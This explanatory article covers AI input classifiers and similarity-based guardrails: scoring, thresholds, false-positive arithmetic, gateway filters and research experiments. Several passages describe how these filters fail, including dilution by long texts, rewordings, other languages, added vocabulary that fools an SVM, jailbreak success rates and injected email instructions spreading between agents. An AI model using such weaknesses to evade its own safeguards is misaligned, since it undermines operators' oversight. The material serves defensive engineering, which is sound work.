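# Using a second AI model to screen another model's inputs for restricted content, and how it fails

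## How a second model screens another model's inputs

An input classifier, also called a guardrail or safety filter, is a model that reads what people send to an AI service and scores it for restricted content, while a different model writes the answers. Developers use input classifiers to keep the main model away from certain subjects, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, and to catch prompts designed to get around the main model's training. A simple one takes a few lines of code, and OpenAI published a worked example in *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023). Anthropic runs much more elaborate ones on every request to its Claude Fable models, the strongest it offers to the public.

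All of these systems let some restricted requests through and block some permitted ones. Much of the engineering is deciding how many of each mistake to accept.

### From request to answer

Suppose a nursing student attaches a lab report to a chat and asks what the high white-cell count means. The service sends the input classifier everything that the main model is about to read, which is often more than the latest message. On the Fable models, the checks also cover files, memory, web search results and content from connected apps, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic warns in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

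The classifier returns a score from 0 to 1, say 0.02. The developer has set a threshold of 0.5, and the system acts only on scores at or above it. The request therefore passes, the main model answers, and the student has no reason to suspect that a second model was involved.

Next the student asks how manufacturers grow the weakened virus for a live vaccine, and the score comes back as 0.61. The developer has already chosen how the system responds to such a score. It can refuse and show a fixed message, reroute the request to a less capable model, or hold the request for review by a person or a slower, more accurate classifier. Anthropic uses the second option, called fallback, for most flagged requests to Fable. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes a filter for off-topic prompts that outputs a probability so that developers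 can set the level for refusal or escalation according to how much risk the application can tolerate.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a program that calls one of the screened Claude models receives this kind of refusal as a normal response rather than an error. A label marks the response as a refusal and usually names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer's software can then automatically retry the request on another model.

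The check takes time, and it can run before the main model or alongside it. If the classifier runs first, the main model never runs on a blocked request, but every permitted request has to wait. OpenAI's example starts the classifier and the main model together. If the classifier rejects the request, the program cancels the main model's work and sends a canned reply; otherwise it waits for the answer and passes it on. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking firm ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes such a classifier as "a tax on every request", which seems fair, since users did not ask for the check and nearly all of them would pass it.

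### Why developers use a separate model

Developers train chat models to refuse many requests for restricted content, but this training fails against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get restricted help past a system's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much a second model adds. They had offered outside testers money to break into a guarded Anthropic model, and they ran a random sample of the testers' prompts against several versions of the system. They counted an attack as a success if the answer held at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model without safety training, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the model's inputs reduced it to 2%, and adding another on its outputs reduced it to 0.5%.

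The 16% baseline is low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers, so even an unprotected model no longer gave the answer they wanted. More importantly, the system they attacked was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat site, which made attacks easier to block. Sharma and colleagues later built an improved version that let even fewer of the sampled attacks through, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the same site. The advantage therefore appears to hold at a more realistic level of strictness, although the testers never got to design attacks against that version.

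A separate classifier is also easier to adjust than the main model. The main model refuses in prose, without a score, so a developer who wants slightly fewer refusals has to retrain it or rewrite its instructions and see what happens. A classifier gives each input a score, and the developer can move the threshold for blocking. Chua and colleagues add that developers can update an external filter without retraining the model behind it, which lets them respond faster to new threats. Anthropic updated a filter this way in August 2026, when it rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier on Fable 5 and retrained the classifier on them (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

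A separate model can also apply a narrower definition of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers they built from a raw language model performed better than those they built from one that had already gone through safety training. They suspect that habits from safety training get in the way. For instance, a model may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, when the classifier's rules concern only chemical weapons.

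The second model can still be fooled. OpenAI warned that a general chat model prompted to do the screening has the same vulnerabilities as the main model, and that a single manipulative input may get past both. The second model is also often smaller than the one it guards, to reduce cost, and knows less. If it cannot understand an expert's question, it can judge little more than whether the question sounds dangerous. Sharma and colleagues found many more false alarms on very difficult chemistry questions than on easier ones, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

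### What a developer can restrict

The simplest thing to restrict is a subject, and biology is the standard example. As of August 2026, Anthropic sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model because it considered them dual use, meaning the same help serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

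Blocking a whole subject is crude, so many developers try to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones within it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier that anyone can download. Its developers wrote rules that list the behaviour to block in each area and the legitimate contexts to allow, such as journalism, victim support and historical discussion. They used these rules to build harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. A subject restriction can also name the only subjects allowed. In OpenAI's example, a chatbot limited to cats and dogs turned away a user who wanted to talk about horses.

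A developer can also restrict a type of request, whatever its subject. Anthropic blocks requests for a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply. A template that has the model fill in a "scratchpad" section before it answers can trigger the block, even if the question is about train timetables. Anthropic says that asking for a short explanation of the answer is fine. It probably blocks these requests to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, since it lists distillation among the things its classifiers cover. Anthropic doesn't offer a weaker model as a fallback for these requests, so the user has to reword them.

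A screening model may also flag an input because of its format. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for an older model, Anthropic advised developers to avoid long system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) with intricate conditional logic, because convoluted instructions can resemble an attempt to disguise a request. Encoded data could also trigger the filters, including the strings of letters and digits that programmers use to label versions of their code. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifier to flag every attempt to teach the main model a cipher, regardless of what the cipher concealed. Likewise, the classifier in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) has instructions to label the "structural wrapper" of a request and disregard its topic.

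Format rules are used because a classifier that cannot read a disguised message may still be able to detect the disguise. These rules also inconvenience people who have an innocent reason to paste in unreadable text, as programmers often do.

### Three ways to get a score

One method compares the input with stored examples of restricted requests. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meaning tend to lie close together. A program then calculates a similarity score between the new input's embedding and the stored ones, usually cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two embeddings. The score does not measure whether the resemblance matters. A doctor who asks how to treat a poisoning and a poisoner who asks how to cause one use many of the same words, and the embeddings of their questions may well be close together.

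Another method is to train a classifier on labelled text. The developer collects or generates many examples, labels each one as restricted or permitted, and adjusts the model until its output separates the two groups. The resulting score estimates how likely an input is to be restricted. Two inputs can receive similar scores even if they share almost no words. If the training data contain the doctor's question and the poisoner's question under opposite labels, along with enough similar examples, the classifier can learn to tell them apart. A guard model is a language model trained to check prompts or responses against a list of harm categories.

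A language model can produce a score because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Sharma and colleagues placed the whole input inside a description of the task and ended with the first words of a verdict, "The dialog was", for the model to continue. The probability of the continuation that means "harmful" can serve as the score, and training on labelled examples makes the score more accurate.

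A developer with no training data can use a prompted judge, a general language model that receives a written policy together with the input and decides whether the input falls under the policy as the judge interprets it. In an example from an OpenAI guide, the policy allows only cats and dogs as topics, and the judge answers "allowed" or "not_allowed". A one-word answer gives the developer no threshold to adjust, which is one reason to ask for a grade instead. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI has a judge grade the main model's replies from 1 to 5 and blocks any reply graded 3 or higher.

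Of the three methods, only embedding comparison measures similarity directly. Trained classifiers and prompted judges estimate whether an input belongs to a category, which does not require the input to be near any particular stored example. People describe all three as measuring "similarity to restricted content", which can mislead, because a trained classifier's score does not establish whether the input resembles anything in its training data.

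Prompted and trained classifiers can use the same task description. Sharma and colleagues did this when they compared their trained input classifier with a prompted version. They preferred training because it let them work on weaknesses systematically as testers exposed them, and because a specialised model can be smaller and cheaper to run.

### The two errors and the threshold

A false positive is a permitted input that the classifier flags. A false negative is a restricted input that it misses. Counts of these errors mean little without knowing how many inputs there were, so developers work with shares:

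- Recall is the share of restricted inputs that the classifier flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are restricted: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted inputs that the classifier flags: false positives ÷ all permitted inputs.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are restricted, while the false-positive rate is the fraction of permitted inputs that the screening model flags. Permitted inputs usually far outnumber flagged ones, so the false-positive rate has a much larger denominator.

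Suppose a classifier scores ten requests. The six permitted ones get 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70, and the four restricted ones get 0.40, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95. The developer tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Restricted requests flagged (recall) | Permitted requests flagged (false-positive rate) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 57% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 60% |
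| 0.80 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 100% |

A lower threshold blocks more restricted requests, but it also blocks more permitted ones, which annoys more users. No threshold classifies all ten requests correctly, because one restricted request scored 0.40 and one permitted request scored 0.70. To miss fewer restricted requests while also blocking fewer permitted ones, the developer needs a classifier that pushes the scores of the two groups further apart.

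The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. OpenAI recommended a much stricter setting against jailbreaks than for its pet chatbot, where a false negative might at worst leave someone with the wrong breed of dog. Artificial Analysis suggests that creative tools and consumer chat should lean towards letting inputs through, and that clinical tools and child safety systems should lean towards blocking them. Developers often limit false positives first. They run the classifier on harmless traffic, set the threshold so that it flags no more than a fixed share, and then measure recall at that threshold.

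### Why rare harms demand very low false-positive rates

Four of the ten requests above were restricted, which is an unrealistically high share. On a public service with narrow restrictions, nearly everyone asks for something harmless, and this changes the arithmetic a great deal.

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. A classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of the harmful requests and misses 5.

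| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% |

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds respectable, and it means that roughly 99 of every 100 flags land on somebody harmless. At 0.05% it is still about five in every six. The general formula, with *b* for the share of requests that are harmful, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate, is

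precision = *bR* ÷ (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

When the base rate *b* is tiny, the false-positive rate *F* has to be as low as about *bR*, where *R* is recall, for precision to reach one half. Here that is just under 1 in 10,000, close to the base rate itself. Raising recall to 100% would add only five true flags, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% removes about 9,500 false ones.

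The same effect makes it risky to rely on precision measured on a test set. Artificial Analysis used one collection of 450 prompts, of which 200 are unsafe, and another in which roughly 7% are toxic. With the same 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate on all three, the invented classifier would have a precision of about 99% on the first collection, 88% on the second, and 1% on the million requests.

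A user's chance of being wrongly blocked grows with the number of requests they send. If false positives were random, someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block each day at a false positive rate of 1%, and about a 2.5% chance at a rate of 0.05%. In practice, false positives fall mostly on people whose ordinary work is close to the restricted subject, so a low average rate can hide frequent wrongful blocks for biologists.

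Developers can reach rates this low, at least for narrow restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a system meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused 0.05% of harmless queries during one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Its predecessor had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. In the invented example, a false-positive rate of 0.38% would mean about 3,800 false flags and a precision of 2.4%.

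The real share of harmful requests is much harder to measure than any of these rates, because nothing marks the ones that a classifier misses. Developers therefore measure recall on test sets of known attacks and have to hope that real attackers behave similarly.

How much precision a system needs also depends on what happens after a flag. Developers can tolerate more false flags when a flag only triggers a second check than when it triggers a refusal, because false refusals frustrate users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a system in which a classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of all traffic to a more accurate one. Nearly all of those flags must have been false, but few of the users affected would have noticed, because the second classifier's result determined the outcome.

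## Filters that compare inputs with stored examples

A filter that compares inputs with stored examples takes very little work to set up, because an administrator only has to write a few example phrases and set a similarity threshold. Several companies offer this filter as a setting in an AI gateway, the software that an organisation runs between its own applications and the AI models they call. The gateway is a convenient place for a filter because every request already passes through it. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* and API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describe two of these filters in some detail.

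### From stored phrases to a decision

In an example from WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*, a fuller page on the same filter, the stored phrases include "How to hack into a system" and "Create malicious code". A question about how computer security works should pass, and a question about breaking into a computer should not. The gateway decides in five steps:

1. When the filter starts, the gateway sends the stored phrases to an embedding model and keeps the embedding of each one.
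2. When a request arrives, the gateway extracts the text and has the same model embed it.
3. The gateway computes the cosine similarity between the new embedding and every stored one.
4. It takes the highest of these scores, because one close match is enough.
5. It blocks the request if the highest score reaches the threshold.

For two embeddings *a* and *b*, each a list of *n* numbers, the cosine similarity is

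cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ². The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the stored phrases have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new request has the embedding (4, 3), whose length is 5. The request's similarity is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 to the first phrase and 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 to the second. The filter uses the higher score, 0.80, so it blocks the request at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.85.

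The threshold can be expressed as an angle. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to about 41 degrees and a cosine of 0.85 to about 32 degrees. The filter blocks any input that falls inside a cone centered on a stored phrase, and raising the threshold narrows all the cones. The request lies about 37 degrees from the first phrase, so that phrase's cone includes it at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.85.

Most of the delay comes from the embedding model. WSO2 estimates that embedding adds 100 to 500 milliseconds to a request, while the comparisons typically take under 10.

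### Deny lists and allow lists

The stored phrases above form a deny list, which blocks any input that resembles an entry, whereas an allow list blocks any input that resembles none of its entries. In WSO2's example, a coding assistant's allow list contains phrases such as "write code" and "debug this function". A request that scores below the threshold of 0.60 against every phrase never reaches the main model.

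An administrator can use both lists at once. A request then passes only if its highest deny-list score is below the deny threshold and its highest allow-list score is at or above the allow threshold. API7 checks the deny list first and blocks any request that matches both lists. Giving the deny list priority seems right, because otherwise a user could get a forbidden request through by placing it inside a request about an approved topic.

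A deny list blocks requests that match it, while an allow list admits only those that match. Raising the threshold makes matches harder to get, so the deny list blocks fewer requests and the allow list blocks more. WSO2 confusingly describes higher deny thresholds as "stricter blocking", although under its own rule they block fewer requests. In the API Manager version of WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*, both lists share a single threshold, so an administrator who raises it because the deny list is catching harmless requests will also make the allow list reject more requests.

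Some products also reverse the scale. The similar filter in Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* reports a distance, so a lower number means a closer match. Anyone moving a rule between gateways has to check whether higher or lower numbers mean a closer match.

Allow lists can block small talk. API7's gateway checks each message separately and refuses the whole request if any message matches nothing on the allow list, so a customer who writes "ok, thanks" during a conversation about a refund may stop getting answers. API7 therefore advises setting the threshold according to the weakest match that the service should accept.

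### Picking a number

For deny lists, WSO2 recommends a similarity threshold of 0.85 to 0.94 in most cases, warns that 0.60 to 0.74 "may block loosely related prompts", and advises against anything lower. But it also suggests starting at 0.65, which is the default. Perhaps administrators are meant to start by blocking broadly and then raise the threshold, but WSO2 suggests the same starting point for allow lists, where 0.65 is fairly permissive.

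API7's example deny list uses a threshold of 0.47, within the range that WSO2 advises against. API7 chose that number to separate two test messages, one about the weather and one telling the model to disregard its instructions, and says it is "not a recommended production value". Thresholds vary just as much elsewhere. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found fixed cosine thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95 in the software he examined, most of which was not built to screen prompts.

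Much of this disagreement arises because a cosine of 0.8 indicates different degrees of similarity with different embedding models. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) tested six common models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

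The scores differ because training confines embeddings to a narrow range of directions, and that range is narrower in some models than in others. Even unrelated texts therefore have embeddings that point roughly the same way. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), randomly paired online comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.111 with one sentence-embedding model and 0.520 with another. With the second model, the average random pair would count as a match at a threshold of 0.47.

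API7 found the same thing with screening in *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*. The company tested five embedding models on deny lists of four examples each, covering subjects such as weapons, illicit drugs and jailbreaks. The English part of the test had 75 texts the filter should block and 40 harmless ones, 25 of them on related topics. The last column below gives the lowest threshold at which each model flagged at most 5% of the harmless texts.

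| Embedding model | Highest score, unrelated harmless text | Highest score, related harmless text | Median score, text to block | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 0.43 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 0.47 |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 0.63 |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.61 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.67 |

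A threshold of 0.55 would flag none of the harmless texts with the first model and 55% of them with the last. WSO2 uses the model in the second row, text-embedding-3-small, in a sample configuration. With that model, WSO2's default threshold of 0.65 would have flagged none of API7's harmless texts but missed more than half of the texts it was supposed to block. The recommended 0.85 would have missed at least as many. Other lists and other traffic would give different figures, but a single table of threshold ranges cannot suit every model that WSO2 supports.

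Tacheny proposes correcting each model's cosines with an increasing function that converts them to the scale of the human ratings. At a threshold of 0.8, the correction raised the share of accepted pairs that people also considered similar from 29–73% across the six models to 79–86%. This would make thresholds easier to reuse across models, but it would not make any single filter more accurate. An increasing function keeps the inputs in the same order, so any threshold on the corrected scores accepts the same inputs as some threshold on the original cosines.

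### Scoring texts before choosing

API7 tells its customers to choose the filter's threshold by testing. The administrator scores a set of texts that the filter should block and a set that the service should answer. A test panel shows each text's score, the current threshold and the closest stored example. The administrator then picks a threshold that gives an acceptable balance of errors and runs the filter in monitor mode, in which the gateway records scores for real traffic but blocks nothing. The administrator turns on blocking only after reviewing those scores, and repeats the process if the embedding model, examples or traffic change.

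The gateway records a score for every request it screens, including those it would have allowed. If it recorded only alerts, a filter with a deny threshold slightly above all the scores would produce none and look as if it had never run.

API7's example allow list holds three customer-support questions. Off-topic requests scored at most 0.180 against it, while genuine support requests scored from 0.309, for a question about order status, to 0.574, for one about a delivery, so the two groups separate cleanly. API7 set the threshold at 0.3, which classifies all the test requests correctly. However, the order-status question passes by only 0.009, and a slightly different wording might be blocked. A threshold near 0.25 would have been about midway between the two groups.

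With deny lists, the groups usually overlap, so the administrator has to choose between more false positives and more false negatives. API7's limit of 5% false positives allows two false alarms among 40 harmless texts. That is too few to measure the rate precisely, so the true rate could be higher than 5%. However, more than half of those texts were on related topics, so ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms than the test did.

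WSO2's method is less formal. The company suggests starting from the default and adjusting it, and offers an optional setting that returns the matched phrase and its score whenever the filter blocks an input. Kong has a similar option but recommends it only for development and trusted internal users, because it would show outsiders how the filter works.

### Restricted passages in long texts

An embedding model produces one embedding for a whole text, however many subjects the text covers. A short restricted passage may therefore have little effect on the score, a problem API7 calls dilution.

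In the two-dimensional example, suppose the deny list contains only one phrase, whose embedding is (1, 0). A sentence with the same embedding scores 1.0 on its own. If the message also contains a harmless sentence with the embedding (0, 1), and the model averages the two, the message's embedding is (0.5, 0.5). Its similarity to the denied phrase is then 0.71, below a threshold of 0.75. With three such harmless sentences, the score drops to 0.32.

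Real models process the whole text together instead of averaging separate sentence embeddings, but the effect is similar. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that under averaging, the more a text's sentences differ from one another, the further the text's embedding moves, on average, from those of its individual sentences. They found the same relationship when they joined sentences from scientific papers into ten-sentence texts and embedded each text as a whole. Variety among the sentences matters most, so a long text's embedding stays much closer to its sentences if the text keeps to one subject than if it wanders.

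API7 reduces dilution by scoring each message separately, starting with the newest. It stops after eight messages by default, so administrators who expect longer conversations have to raise the limit. WSO2 lets administrators choose which part of a request to screen. If they don't, the filter embeds the entire request body as one text, which can include the conversation history and technical settings along with the question.

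Scoring each message separately doesn't help when the restricted passage and the harmless text are in the same message. Splitting long messages into smaller pieces would probably catch more of these passages. It would also cause more false alarms, because the filter acts on the highest score and each extra piece is another chance of a false match.

### Harmless neighbours and missed rewordings

The table of API7's results shows that harmless and restricted texts can have similar scores. With text-embedding-3-small, the highest-scoring harmless text on a related topic reached 0.498, above the median for the texts to block. On four of the five models, between 44% and 57% of the texts to block scored no higher than the top harmless one. This comparison is harsh because it depends on a single harmless text, which may be unusual, but no threshold completely separates the two groups.

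API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026) gives an example of such a neighbour. A customer reports a suspected attack and quotes the attacker's message. The quotation may match the deny list almost perfectly, although the customer is trying to help. API7 points out that the similarity score is not the probability that a request is malicious.

The filter mainly recognises rewordings that stay close to a stored example, so it can miss requests that fall between examples. At the thresholds in the table, all five models caught every close paraphrase of a deny example. For texts with the same goal but unrelated wording, recall fell to 13% with bge-m3, 73% with gemini-embedding-001, and 20% to 40% with the other three models. Each of these figures is based on only 15 texts, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

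These filters can also miss restricted text that is in a different language from the stored examples. With text-embedding-3-large and an English deny list, the median score of the texts to block was 0.487 in English, above the model's threshold of 0.43, but 0.378 in Chinese, below it. Using a Chinese list raised the Chinese median to 0.463. Some models did almost as well across languages. Kong acknowledges the same weakness, and both companies tell customers to test with the languages their users write in.

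Adding examples to the deny list closes gaps, but each new example can also block harmless requests that resemble it. At a fixed similarity threshold, adding examples never unblocks a request. API7 concludes that a similarity filter should not be the only control for an important policy and suggests pairing it with keyword rules and a dedicated moderation service.

### How to word a topic

The choice of phrases matters as much as the threshold. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* gives the most specific advice on wording, though for a different kind of filter. Cloudflare, an internet security company, uses a zero-shot classifier, which scores a prompt against a written topic description without being trained on that topic. Customers can write up to 20 descriptions of at most 50 characters each.

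Cloudflare recommends using a verb phrase of three to six words to describe what the user is trying to do. Its example is "seeking financial advice", which matches a user who asks whether to put savings into index funds but not one who mentions that the finance team has finished its quarterly report. "Financial advice" matches both users. The single word "finance" is worse because it matches almost anything to do with money, including expense reports.

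A description causes false positives if it is too broad and false negatives if it is too narrow. A list of competitors' names catches passing mentions of those companies and misses every competitor not on the list, so Cloudflare prefers the description "seeking info on competitors". Lists also fail because the model uses only the item before the first comma, so a description that names four car makers detects questions about only one of them.

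Cloudflare wrote this advice for its own model, but it probably applies to stored examples too. Some of WSO2's sample phrases, such as "Customer service inquiry", are labels that no customer would type. API7's allow list uses questions that customers ask, such as how to get a refund for an order, which are probably closer to real requests.

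## Two experiments on similarity filters: export-control questions and agent messages

The gateway filters compare each input with every stored example. A simpler design averages the examples' embeddings and compares each input only with that average, called the centroid. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) tested a centroid filter against a trained classifier in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*. Both systems guarded a chatbot that answers questions in Japanese about export control, the rules on which goods and technology may be sent abroad.

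Their main worry was cost, because the chatbot runs on an expensive model and outsiders could use it for free for unrelated tasks. Both filters therefore work like an allow list, and "restricted" here means off-topic.

### Two filters from 172 questions

Real export-control queries are too sensitive to use as training data, so the researchers had only 86 on-topic questions, all written by an expert who regularly answers such queries from academics. One is about which kinds of satellite are regulated. They drew another 86 off-topic questions at random from a Japanese safety test that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones, such as a question about what kind of disorder ADHD is.

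The centroid filter averages the embeddings of the 86 on-topic questions and rejects any question whose cosine similarity to that average is below a threshold. The off-topic questions are used only to set the threshold, which is chosen to classify as many training questions correctly as possible.

The trained classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary between two groups of points. It allows a question with embedding *q* if

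*w* · *q* + *b* > 0

where *w* is a direction and *b* is a number, both learned from the training questions. Many boundaries may separate the groups, and the SVM prefers the one that leaves the widest gap on either side. With 172 questions and embeddings of 768 numbers or more, some flat boundary will almost always separate the training questions perfectly, so a perfect fit says little about how the SVM will treat new ones.

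The tests used the 34 off-topic questions left over from the first collection and 336 from a second. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) describes the second collection as handwritten, with six questions for each of 56 kinds of harm. The questions are straightforward and contain no jailbreak attempts. Rzepka and colleagues made them harder to screen by adding one to five randomly chosen export-control terms to each. The table gives recall on the 336 questions for each of five embedding models.

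| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |

Only the first row of the table supports Rzepka and colleagues' conclusion that the centroid filter resists added vocabulary better than the SVM. With the other four models, the SVM refused more of the 336 questions at every number of added terms, often by a wide margin. In the smaller test, the centroid filter also did better with the Japanese BERT model at four and five added terms, but each question in that test accounts for three percentage points.

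A bigger problem is that the researchers used all 86 export-control questions for training and never tested either filter on new ones, so neither filter has a measured false-positive rate. A filter that refused everything would score 100% in every column. The gemma2 centroid filter may be excellent, or it may refuse questions from many of the people the chatbot is meant to serve.

The English test has the same gap. The centroid filter refused all 34 translated questions with three of the five models, including the BERT model trained only on Japanese. The researchers take the multilingual models' results as evidence that those models match meaning across languages. However, a filter that treated all English text as unfamiliar would also refuse every English question, including a researcher's question about satellites.

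### Why a boundary and an average fail differently

The SVM classifies an input only by which side of the boundary it falls on, however unusual the input is in other respects. None of its off-topic training questions had export-control terms added, so these terms were a good sign that a question was on-topic. Adding them to an off-topic question therefore moves it towards the permitted side. The centroid filter, by contrast, requires the whole embedding to point in roughly the same direction as the average embedding.

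An invented example with three-number embeddings shows the difference. The first number reflects export-control vocabulary, the second reflects everyday subjects, and the third reflects technical detail that is rare in the training questions. The trained SVM allows any input whose first number is larger than its second. The centroid is (1, 0, 0), with a threshold of 0.75.

An off-topic question has the embedding (1, 3, 0), and both filters refuse it. Added vocabulary contributes (3, 0, 3), because random terms belong to the right field but concern unrelated goods. The sum is (4, 3, 3), which the SVM allows because 4 is more than 3. The question's cosine similarity to the centroid rises from 0.32 to 0.69, which is still too low for the centroid filter, and adding more of the same vocabulary never raises it above 0.73. With a threshold of 0.65, the centroid filter would also have allowed the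 question.

A centroid filter therefore resists added vocabulary better when the embedding model groups the on-topic questions tightly, because tight grouping allows a stricter threshold. This could explain why one model did so well and four did badly, although Rzepka and colleagues did not publish their thresholds. They suggest that the filter measures how purely on-topic an input is, so any extra text moves the input away from the centre. If so, the filter might also refuse a genuine exporter who adds two sentences of background about the company.

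The position of the added terms may matter too, because they came before the question. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found that irrelevant text at the start of a document changed its embedding more than the same text at the end. Their tests included bge-m3, but used documents such as essays and reviews rather than short questions. The bias comes partly from training. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on data whose relevant passages were at the beginning, middle or end, and each model favoured the position it was trained on. Spreading the passages evenly reduced the sensitivity to position by 56–87%.

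For the SVM, Rzepka and colleagues propose adding off-topic questions with export-control vocabulary to the training data, which would teach it that the vocabulary alone is weak evidence. They also suggest running the SVM first and the centroid filter second. That would let less through than either filter alone but also combine their false positives, which nobody has counted. Speed also matters, since the gemma2 model took about ten times as long to run on their laptop as the smaller Sentence-BERT model.

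### When both groups share a topic

The centroid filter had an advantage in this experiment because the questions it had to refuse were on a different topic from the ones it had to allow. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) removed that advantage by comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. It scored each answer by its cosine similarity to the average of known safe answers.

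Kadadekar measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing gives 0.5. On two collections labelled by people, similarity to the safe average gave 0.457 to 0.545, depending on the embedding model and the collection. Ranking the answers by length did better on one of the collections. Scoring by the difference between the safe and unsafe averages gave 0.588 to 0.738 with the same embeddings.

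Suppose the safe answers average (0.6, 0) and the unsafe ones average (0.7, 0.2). The safe average points in the direction (1, 0). Along that direction, safe answers score 0.6 on average and unsafe answers score 0.7, so the filter would rate the unsafe answers as safer. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe average gives (−0.1, −0.2). Along that direction, safe answers average −0.06 and unsafe ones −0.11, so the safe answers correctly score higher.

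More safe examples would not help, because Kadadekar proves that they cannot show whether unsafe answers score higher or lower than safe ones. Adding between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe answers from other prompts recovered most of the improvement.

Kadadekar studied answers rather than inputs, but the same geometry applies to both. A centroid filter may well keep an export-control chatbot on topic, but it would probably be much worse at distinguishing an exporter who asks which licence to apply for from one who asks how to avoid needing one.

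### Screening messages between agents

Developers also use similarity to detect copying. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (November 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier for AI agents that exchange messages. An attacker can plant an instruction in an email, and an agent that reads the email may repeat the instruction in its reply, passing it to the next agent. DonkeyRail checks each reply for text copied from the emails the agent has read.

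DonkeyRail screens what agents write rather than what users type. The experiment is still relevant to input filters because DonkeyRail works the same way, scoring a text's resemblance to stored texts and applying a threshold, and because one agent's reply is the next agent's input.

DonkeyRail measures shared words instead of comparing embeddings. It compares the reply with each of ten emails on three standard measures. BLEU counts shared runs of words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and different forms of a word. DonkeyRail takes the highest value of each and combines them:

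score = σ(8.43 × BLEU − 3.16 × ROUGE-L + 18.38 × METEOR − 7.57)

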